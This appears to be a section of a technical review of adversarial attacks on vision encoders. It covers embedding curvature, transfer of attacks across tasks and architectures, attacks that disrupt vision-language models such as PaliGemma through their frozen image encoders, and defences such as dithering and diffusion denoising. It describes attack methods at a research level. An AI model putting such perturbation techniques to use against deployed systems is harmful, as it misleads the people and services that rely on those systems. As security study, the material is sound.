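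### Whether the embedding map is linear

The 2024 papers explain both the matches and the noise results with a linear approximation. Salman and colleagues describe transformers as containing ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network made only of linear maps and ReLU units is exactly linear within any region where the same units are active. The Jacobian is constant there, so images in the region that differ only by a vector in its null space have the same embedding and form a flat sheet. On this account, these sheets join at their edges to form large piecewise linear surfaces, though this description is only approximate because transformers also use softmax to turn attention scores into weights.

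Besides softmax, the activation function and layer normalisation in standard vision transformers also depart from this description. These models use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. This gives a smooth curve without ReLU's sharp corner, so no region has a constant Jacobian. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which is also nonlinear.

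Self-attention is nonlinear even before softmax. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, write the attention scores for a set of patch vectors X as A(X) = X W Xᵀ, where W combines the learned query and key maps. If the vectors change by P, the scores become

A(X + P) = A(X) + A(P) + X W Pᵀ + P W Xᵀ

Doubling P doubles the last two terms but quadruples A(P). The response is therefore close to linear only while P is small.

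None of this affects the counting argument, which needs only a smooth map. But it means that the surfaces on which images share an embedding are generally curved, so a straight path along the null space of a single Jacobian will gradually leave them.

The linear approximation also fails to predict that most of the noisy parachutes would return to the source's class at σ = 0.03. Under this approximation, noise shifts the target class's lead over the source class by a random amount that averages zero. If the target leads before the noise is added, it must still lead in more than half of the noisy versions, however strong the noise is. The noise must therefore have pushed the embeddings systematically back towards the source. A linear map can't produce this effect, but a curved one can, because its second-order terms don't average to zero. Their average effect grows with σ², which more than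 doubles between 0.02 and 0.03, and this may help explain why the labels change so suddenly. Salman and colleagues suggest that the different singular values at matched and original images may play a role, but say they are still investigating the mechanism.

Their other evidence for linearity includes the path from one source image to its matched version. As the pixels changed in equal steps, the embedding's cosine similarity to each end of the path changed roughly linearly. This is a poor test of whether the embedding itself moved in a straight line. Suppose the two end embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles. Halfway along a straight line between them, the cosine similarity to each end is 0.71. If both similarities changed at a constant rate, they would be 0.5 at the halfway point, and half of the embedding's squared length would lie outside the plane containing the two ends, which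 a straight path never leaves. "Roughly linearly" is too vague to prove that the path was curved, but the plot doesn't establish that it was straight.

Kim and colleagues tested straightness more directly. They altered ImageNet photographs in 50 equal steps, each changing every pixel value by 0.001 in a fixed direction set by the sign of the classification loss's gradient. They measured the angle between each movement of the embedding and the next. In two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, the embedding hardly changed direction. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, it often turned sharply during the early steps and then ran nearly straight. A further check showed that the path bent gradually instead of zigzagging.

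The matching attack's typical change of 0.0045 equals only four or five of these steps, so it would fall within the range where the two transformers' embedding paths turned most. But ImageBind is a much larger model with different training, and not every photograph in Kim's tests lay in a curved region. Kim's results suggest that an embedding path can't be assumed to be straight, but they don't show that Salman and colleagues' path was curved.

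The curvature depends more on a network's components than on whether the network counts as a transformer. Kim and colleagues found that activation functions contributed most, GELU more than ReLU, and that layer normalisation and self-attention added to the curvature in Swin-T. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses GELU and layer normalisation, behaved like the transformers.

Curvature made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Photographs in curved regions more often kept their labels under a ten-step attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.002. When Kim and colleagues first moved an image by a random jump, the embedding then followed a straighter path, and a class boundary was close. A matching run can also cope with curvature by computing a new gradient at each of several thousand steps, so its success is not evidence that the map is linear.

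Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, examined a different kind of path, which an embedding takes through the frames of a natural video. If v_t is the change in the embedding from one frame to the next, the curvature at time t is the angle between v_t and v_{t+1}. Earlier research had found that such sequences follow a straighter path in human perception than in raw pixels.

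Videos traced a more curved path in standard ViT-B/16's representations than in pixel space. The path was less curved in the version trained without labels, using DINO, but still more curved than in pixel space. Most adversarially trained image classifiers, including the transformer CrossViT, made the path straighter than in pixel space, but adversarially trained segmentation networks did not.

A linear map can increase curvature, so high curvature on videos doesn't refute a linear model. Suppose two successive changes between frames are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), about 11 degrees apart. An encoder that multiplies the second coordinate by 10 is linear, but it turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. The video results are therefore weak evidence about the shape of the map near one photograph. They are more relevant to whether ordinary changes in a scene, as well as optimised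 noise, can disturb an embedding.

### Improbable by chance, easy to construct

Mahendran and Vedaldi had to reconcile two findings that seemed to conflict. Researchers could recover much of a picture from its representation in the early layers of a network, or from SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patches. But others had shown that adding a little noise could give any two images nearly identical SIFT representations. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested that these findings could both be true because the second requires adversarial noise "which is very unlikely to occur in natural images". They also remarked that training a network on photographs leaves its behavior essentially unspecified outside natural images.

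By a rough calculation, camera noise is extremely unlikely to reproduce one of these attacks. Suppose a camera adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0045, the typical size of the changes that matched ImageBind's embeddings. The component of that noise along a particular attack pattern also has a standard deviation of 0.0045. The attack has a length of 1.7 in that direction, or 388 standard deviations, and the probability of noise reaching that by chance is less than one in 10^32,000.

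This figure applies to one pattern, and many others might also produce a match. It also assumes that natural variation resembles Gaussian noise, but turning objects, changing light and lens blur alter pixels in coordinated ways. Some of these changes could affect sensitive directions much more than random noise does. Harrington and colleagues provide some evidence of this for ResNet50. The ordinary version's probability for the correct label fluctuated more across the frames of natural videos than the adversarially trained version's did. These fluctuations are far milder than an exact match with an unrelated image, so they don't overturn the rarity argument, but they suggest that the ordinary network's excess sensitivity isn't confined to optimised images.

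The main reply to the rarity argument is that an attacker can search for matched images instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the match, so the attacker can adjust all the pixels at once. Matching succeeded for every Imagenette photograph and every wrong class, so having a matched image nearby is typical of photographs, even though a photograph taken at random is almost certain not to be a matched image itself. Similarly, there are rational numbers as close as you like to any real number, but a real number picked at random has zero probability of being rational.

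The attacker may not have to search again for each image. Wang and colleagues created a single noise pattern that disrupted pathology encoders on images that weren't used to make it. That attack separated embeddings instead of matching them to chosen targets, but it shows that a pattern can be very unlikely to occur by chance and still be easy to reuse.

How much rarity matters in practice therefore depends on where the images come from. A clinic that photographs its own patients and controls the files mainly has to worry about how often harmful patterns arise by accident, and the noise tests are mildly reassuring about that. A service that accepts files from strangers has to assume that someone will search for those patterns deliberately. The argument about meaning also depends on the standard applied, because rare exceptions are compatible with embeddings reflecting meaning on average but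 not in every case.

Optimisation can also find such images when nobody intends an attack. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who were trying to visualise what networks represent, added penalties to their loss to keep the search close to natural-looking images. The same difficulty arises in any system that adjusts pixels to improve an encoder's output, because the adjusted images no longer come from the distribution in which the exceptions are rare.

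## Whether the finding is specific to vision transformers and carries over to other tasks

The case against embeddings mostly concerns vision transformers, and it assumes that one altered image will mislead every application built on an encoder. Transformers might be unusually fragile, and one altered image might mislead dozens of applications, but either could be true without the other.

### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

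Embedding matching doesn't depend on self-attention. Sabour et al. and Engstrom et al. both matched embeddings on convolutional networks. The nine encoders that the Florida State group tested in 2024 were all transformers, so those tests offer no comparison with convolutional networks, and it remains open whether transformers are easier or harder to match.

Most of the relevant comparisons tested classifiers, and the early ones disagreed. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reviews them. Aldahdooh and colleagues (2021) and Kim and Lee (2022), among others, found transformers more resistant than convolutional networks. A common explanation was that convolutional networks depend heavily on high-frequency patterns, meaning differences between neighbouring pixels, and transformers do not. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021)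 found the two about equally vulnerable, as did Bai and colleagues (2021) after training both in the same way. Bai's result suggests that some of the earlier differences came from training rather than architecture.

Newer encoders are even harder to compare fairly. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, describe the difficulties of comparing self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels. DINOv2 was trained on over 140 million images, far more than the others. Only its largest version is fully self-supervised, because the smaller ones were trained to imitate it. MAE was trained only on ImageNet, but a linear classifier performs rather poorly on its embeddings, so its developers also fine-tuned part of the network. A difference in robustness between two of these encoders could come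 from the data, the training method, the fine-tuning or the architecture.

An attack can also suit one architecture better than another. One of the attacks that Çağatan and colleagues used takes the logarithm of a layer's average activation. This works with ReLU units but not with the GELU units in vision transformers, whose average activation can be negative, so they had to take the absolute value first. If such an attack does less damage to a transformer, that may be because it was designed for a different architecture.

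Even a fair ranking of classifiers by robustness may not hold for their embeddings. Moving an embedding in one direction may be enough to fool a classifier, but matching a target embedding requires getting every coordinate right. Suppose encoder A multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and encoder B multiplies both by 2. A classifier reads only the first coordinate and changes its label when that coordinate rises by 1. This takes an input change of 0.1 with A and 0.5 with B, so B looks five times as robust. To match a target that is 1 higher in both coordinates, A needs an input change of length √(0.1² + 10²), or about 10, while B needs √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, which makes B about 14 times as easy to match.

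Results on real encoders hint at the same problem. Pulfer and colleagues attacked three encoders on Imagenette, using both a classifier's loss and their separating attack. The classifier attack reduced accuracy to 4.4% with DINOv2, 5.1% with MSN and 5.9% with MAE. MAE did best in this test, whereas MSN had done best against the separating attack. The gaps in the classifier test are too small to mean much. But the separating attack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.2%, so the classifier attack can't have found the most harmful images, even though it targeted the classifier directly. Ranking encoders by their accuracy under the classifier attack therefore partly measures how well the attack's search worked.

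CLIP would allow a better test because it exists with both convolutional and transformer encoders. Researchers could run the same matching attack on both at several perturbation bounds and compare the share of the original distance that remains. Without such a test, the evidence doesn't show whether transformers are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks.

### One altered image, several tasks

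The Florida State group argued that a matched image should mislead every component that uses its embedding, but they checked this mainly with classifiers. Pulfer and colleagues tested more tasks, using separating attacks on 18 vision transformer encoders. The encoders came from seven training methods and had from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The distortion was set at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which means pixel values typically changed by 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps.

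The researchers compared attacks on the embedding with attacks on a particular task's loss. In the next table, segmentation scores are the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100. The photographs come from PascalVOC, a standard dataset of everyday objects.

| Attack | Small DINOv2, classification | Small DINOv2, segmentation | Base DINOv2, classification | Base DINOv2, segmentation |
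| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Class token and patch vectors | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The paper measures how effective an attack is on a task it wasn't aimed at by dividing the damage the attack does by the damage done by an attack aimed at that task. For example, the segmentation attack lowers the small model's classification accuracy by 55.7 points and the classification attack lowers it by 96.3, so the segmentation attack is 58% as effective at disrupting classification. By this measure, every attack on the embedding was at least 80% as effective as the attack aimed at the task.

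Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on one task carry over poorly to others. The table supports this for the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy above 40%. But on the small model, the classification attack damaged segmentation about as much as the class-token attack did, and on the base model it did more damage. An attacker who knows only about the classifier can therefore do a lot of harm on other tasks.

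The image retrieval test used photographs of Oxford buildings. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct picture ranks above every wrong one. On the easy queries, the separating attack reduced the score from 82.1 to 0.6 with the small DINOv2 encoder, from 87.9 to 1.0 with the large one, and from 85.2 to 7.4 with the giant one, so size helped slightly.

The paper mentions depth estimation but doesn't measure it. Silva and colleagues measured it using DINOv2 encoders and a bound of 8/255. With the small encoder, their best attack without knowledge of the task raised the depth error from 0.49 to 1.50, while an attack designed for depth raised it to 2.60. By Pulfer and colleagues' measure, the first attack is about 48% as effective as the second. With the base encoder, the figure is about 39%. Damage to the embedding spreads to depth estimation, but much less completely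 than to classification or retrieval.

### Attacking attention as well as the embedding

Silva and colleagues' attack targets both the attention in the last layer and the embedding. One part of the loss multiplies each attention weight in that layer by its original value and sums the products. Lowering this sum moves attention away from the patches that originally received most of it. The other part moves the embedding away from its starting point.

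The formula for the combined loss can't be right as printed. It adds the distance between the original and altered embeddings and minimises the total, which would pull the altered embedding back towards the original. Elsewhere the paper describes minimising the dot product of the two embeddings, which would push them apart, and the results suggest that the code did something like this.

At a bound of 2/255, attacking only the embedding of a ViT-B/16 classifier succeeded on 97.9% of ImageNet photographs. Attacking only attention succeeded on 86.4%, and attacking both succeeded on 98.4%. Adding attention to the embedding attack therefore helps very little on classification, which is another reason to doubt that self-attention is the main weakness.

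On tasks that depend on where things are, the attention attack did more damage than the embedding attack. With the small DINOv2 encoder and a bound of 8/255, the attention attack reduced a segmentation score from 42.0 to 0.8, while the embedding attack reduced it to 2.6. For depth, the attention attack raised the base encoder's error to 1.35, while the embedding attack raised it to 1.07. These results fit Pulfer and colleagues' finding that attacks on the patch vectors damage segmentation more than attacks on the class token. Labeling individual pixels requires information about individual patches, so a single vector for the whole image is a less direct target.

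### Language models with a frozen encoder

If a language model takes in images through a fixed encoder, an attacker can disrupt the model by attacking the encoder alone. Pulfer and colleagues did this with PaliGemma, which combines an encoder called SigLIP with the language model Gemma. Their attack computed no gradients through Gemma, which is much larger than SigLIP.

| Typical pixel change | Caption score | Yes/no questions | Questions about numbers | Other questions |
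| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 131.4 | 95.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| 1.4 steps of 255 | 33.0 | 83.4 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| 2.5 steps | 16.4 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 41.6 |
| 4.5 steps | 3.6 | 67.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

The caption score (CIDEr) measures agreement with human-written captions. The other columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly. Accuracy fell least on yes/no questions, but guessing would get about half of them right.

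Some of the wrong captions were specific, such as one that described a cat eating a mouse for a picture of three dogs beside a fire hydrant. Others were vague, such as "some objects on the surface" for two black swans on a pond. Without a target, the attack may move an embedding to a place that resembles another scene or nothing in particular.

Silva and colleagues found similar damage to BLIP-2, another captioning system built on a frozen encoder. On the same scale, their combined attack reduced its caption score from 129 to 7. Two older methods, which construct their attacks from captions as well as images, only reduced it to 88 and 98. Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) applied embedding matching itself to robotics in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, attacking the CLIP encoder that a navigation system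 uses to recognise landmarks.

### Transfer to other encoders

An altered image that disrupts everything built on one encoder may have little effect on another. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, attacks at 40 decibels only occasionally transferred between encoders. DINO and MSN were the most susceptible, and transfer was more likely between encoders of different sizes trained by the same method, but the researchers found no clear pattern.

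Attacks transferred better to other encoders with larger changes and a better search. When ordinary projected gradient descent altered images using an iBOT encoder at 32 decibels, a typical change of about 6 steps, a classifier's accuracy on those images was 85.5% with DINOv2, 75.1% with MSN and 49.5% with MAE. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) lowered these figures to 39.2%, 17.9% and 13.5%. SIA resizes, flips, rotates or otherwise changes blocks of the image at random and averages the gradients over several such copies, which favours perturbations that don't depend on exact pixel positions. The ordinary attack therefore transferred poorly partly because of how it searched.

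Silva and colleagues tested whether an attack on CLIP's transformer transfers to its convolutional version. The attack made a search for the right caption fail for 6.4% of images, compared with 2.4% and 5.5% for ALBEF and TCL, two other models whose image encoders are transformers. In this small comparison, the attack transferred poorly both to the convolutional model and between transformers, at roughly similar rates.

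Pulfer and colleagues also tested whether attacks on a public encoder still work on fine-tuned copies, including copies made with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them. Accuracy on attack images made with the original DINOv2 encoder was 0.2% for that encoder, 10.4% after LoRA and 92.4% after fine-tuning all the weights. A public encoder with a small LoRA update is therefore still vulnerable to attacks on the original. Full fine-tuning protected much better against these images, but it may give little protection against new ones made with the fine-tuned encoder. The tests of Robustness Tokens had the same limitation.

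### Defences that leave the encoder unchanged

Developers can clean up each image before the encoder receives it, instead of retraining the encoder. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested diffusion denoising, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The model may remove the attack along with the noise. The same Geneva team tested a much simpler method in *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026).

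Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels while roughly preserving local averages. With three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The method then spreads the error of 0.1 across neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed, which makes some of them more likely to round up. A person can still recognise the picture, but the rounding disrupts the fine pattern that the attack depends on.

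Each cell below gives the small DINOv2 encoder's score on unaltered images, then under projected gradient descent, then under SIA. The attacks have a bound of 3/255 and are not adapted to the defence. They target each task's own loss, except in retrieval, where they are separating attacks on the embedding.

| Defence | Classification | Segmentation | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.9, 0.0, 0.4 | 79.3, 10.5, 21.3 | 84.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
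| Mirror image | 94.8, 31.5, 1.2 | 79.1, 46.8, 23.4 | 85.5, 82.0, 4.0 |
| Blur | 90.8, 88.6, 69.7 | 71.2, 69.4, 57.5 | 82.1, 81.6, 75.1 |
| Diffusion, low noise | 95.5, 46.3, 2.2 | 79.0, 54.6, 26.0 | 83.8, 81.7, 15.4 |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6, 79.4, 79.4 | 61.3, 61.5, 61.5 | 62.0, 64.6, 58.2 |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7, 87.8, 75.2 | 73.0, 71.0, 60.8 | 77.1, 75.3, 72.0 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8, 89.0, 79.6 | 72.1, 71.4, 64.6 | 77.1, 75.7, 71.7 |

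High-noise diffusion protects well, but without an attack it lowers classification accuracy by 14 points and retrieval performance by 22 points, and raises depth error from 0.55 to 0.79. Dithering followed by blur protects classification equally well and lowers accuracy by 4 points. For retrieval, blur alone does better than dithering both with and without an attack. The retrieval attacks are the ones aimed at the embedding, so the case for dithering is weakest for the attacks most relevant to this report.

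Mirroring the image raises the retrieval score under the ordinary attack from 0.5 to 82.0, so that attack depends on the exact arrangement of the pixels. Blurring the image also undoes most of the attack on this transformer. Blurring mainly removes high-frequency patterns, so the encoder must have been sensitive to them. This complicates the old explanation that transformers are robust because they don't rely on such patterns.

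Larger encoders tolerated dithering better. With the large DINOv2 encoder and three-level dithering, the retrieval score under SIA was 88.9, about the same as the undefended encoder's score on unaltered images. With PaliGemma, three-level dithering raised accuracy on the "other" questions under SIA from 32.7% to 62.2%, but lowered it on unaltered images from 77.1% to 69.2%.

These figures could be too favourable, because a serious attacker would take the defence into account. In the diffusion study, Belousov and colleagues ran the low-noise denoiser inside the attack, and accuracy with that defence fell from 46.3% to 0.0%. Running the high-noise denoiser at every step of projected gradient descent reduced accuracy with that defence from 79.4% to 64.5%, although they describe high-noise diffusion as effective against every attack they tried.

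Under an informed attack, accuracy with the dithering defence fell only about 2 points, from 79.6% to 77.3%. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Belousov and colleagues computed gradients as if it weren't there, a standard workaround that seems to have worked badly here. When the attack dithered the image at every step, it became so weak that even the undefended encoder kept 91.6% accuracy. Dithering at only half of the steps worked better. The attack, as described, also leaves out the blur, although blurring has an exact gradient and would be easy to include. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the defence would survive a determined attacker.

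### What shared damage shows about meaning

An attack damages several tasks at once mainly because the software's components share an embedding and therefore its errors. This would happen even with a perfect encoder, whose embeddings listed exactly what each picture shows. If someone secretly swapped one picture's embedding for another's, every component that used it would fail, but the embeddings would be as meaningful as before.

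A single divergent pair from a real encoder is enough to show that an invisible change can produce the wrong embedding. Showing that the pair also disrupts segmentation and captioning reveals a more serious security problem and rules out the possibility that the attack only exploits a quirk of one classifier. But it adds little evidence about meaning, because all the failures follow from the same displaced embedding.

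The tasks also worked before the attacks disrupted them. Small components can extract object classes, outlines and depth from DINOv2's output without any change to the encoder, so the output must carry much information about what ordinary photographs show. This supports the average form of distinctiveness, but the attacks still count just as much against the worst-case form.

The diffusion study also gives a reason not to judge meaning by distance alone. Rotating photographs moved their class tokens to an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the originals, but classification accuracy was still 82.6%. After an attack and low-noise denoising, the similarity was about 0.9, but accuracy was only 46.3%. The rotation moved the embeddings much farther, but mostly in directions the classifier didn't use.

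A matching attack would allow a more informative test than a separating one. Researchers could alter a photograph of a dog so that its embedding matches that of a photograph of a fish, then check whether the classifier's label, the caption and the answers to questions all describe a fish. If they did, the altered image's embedding would carry coherent content that is wrong for the picture. If they contradicted each other, the match would have reproduced only some of the information about the scene in the target's embedding.
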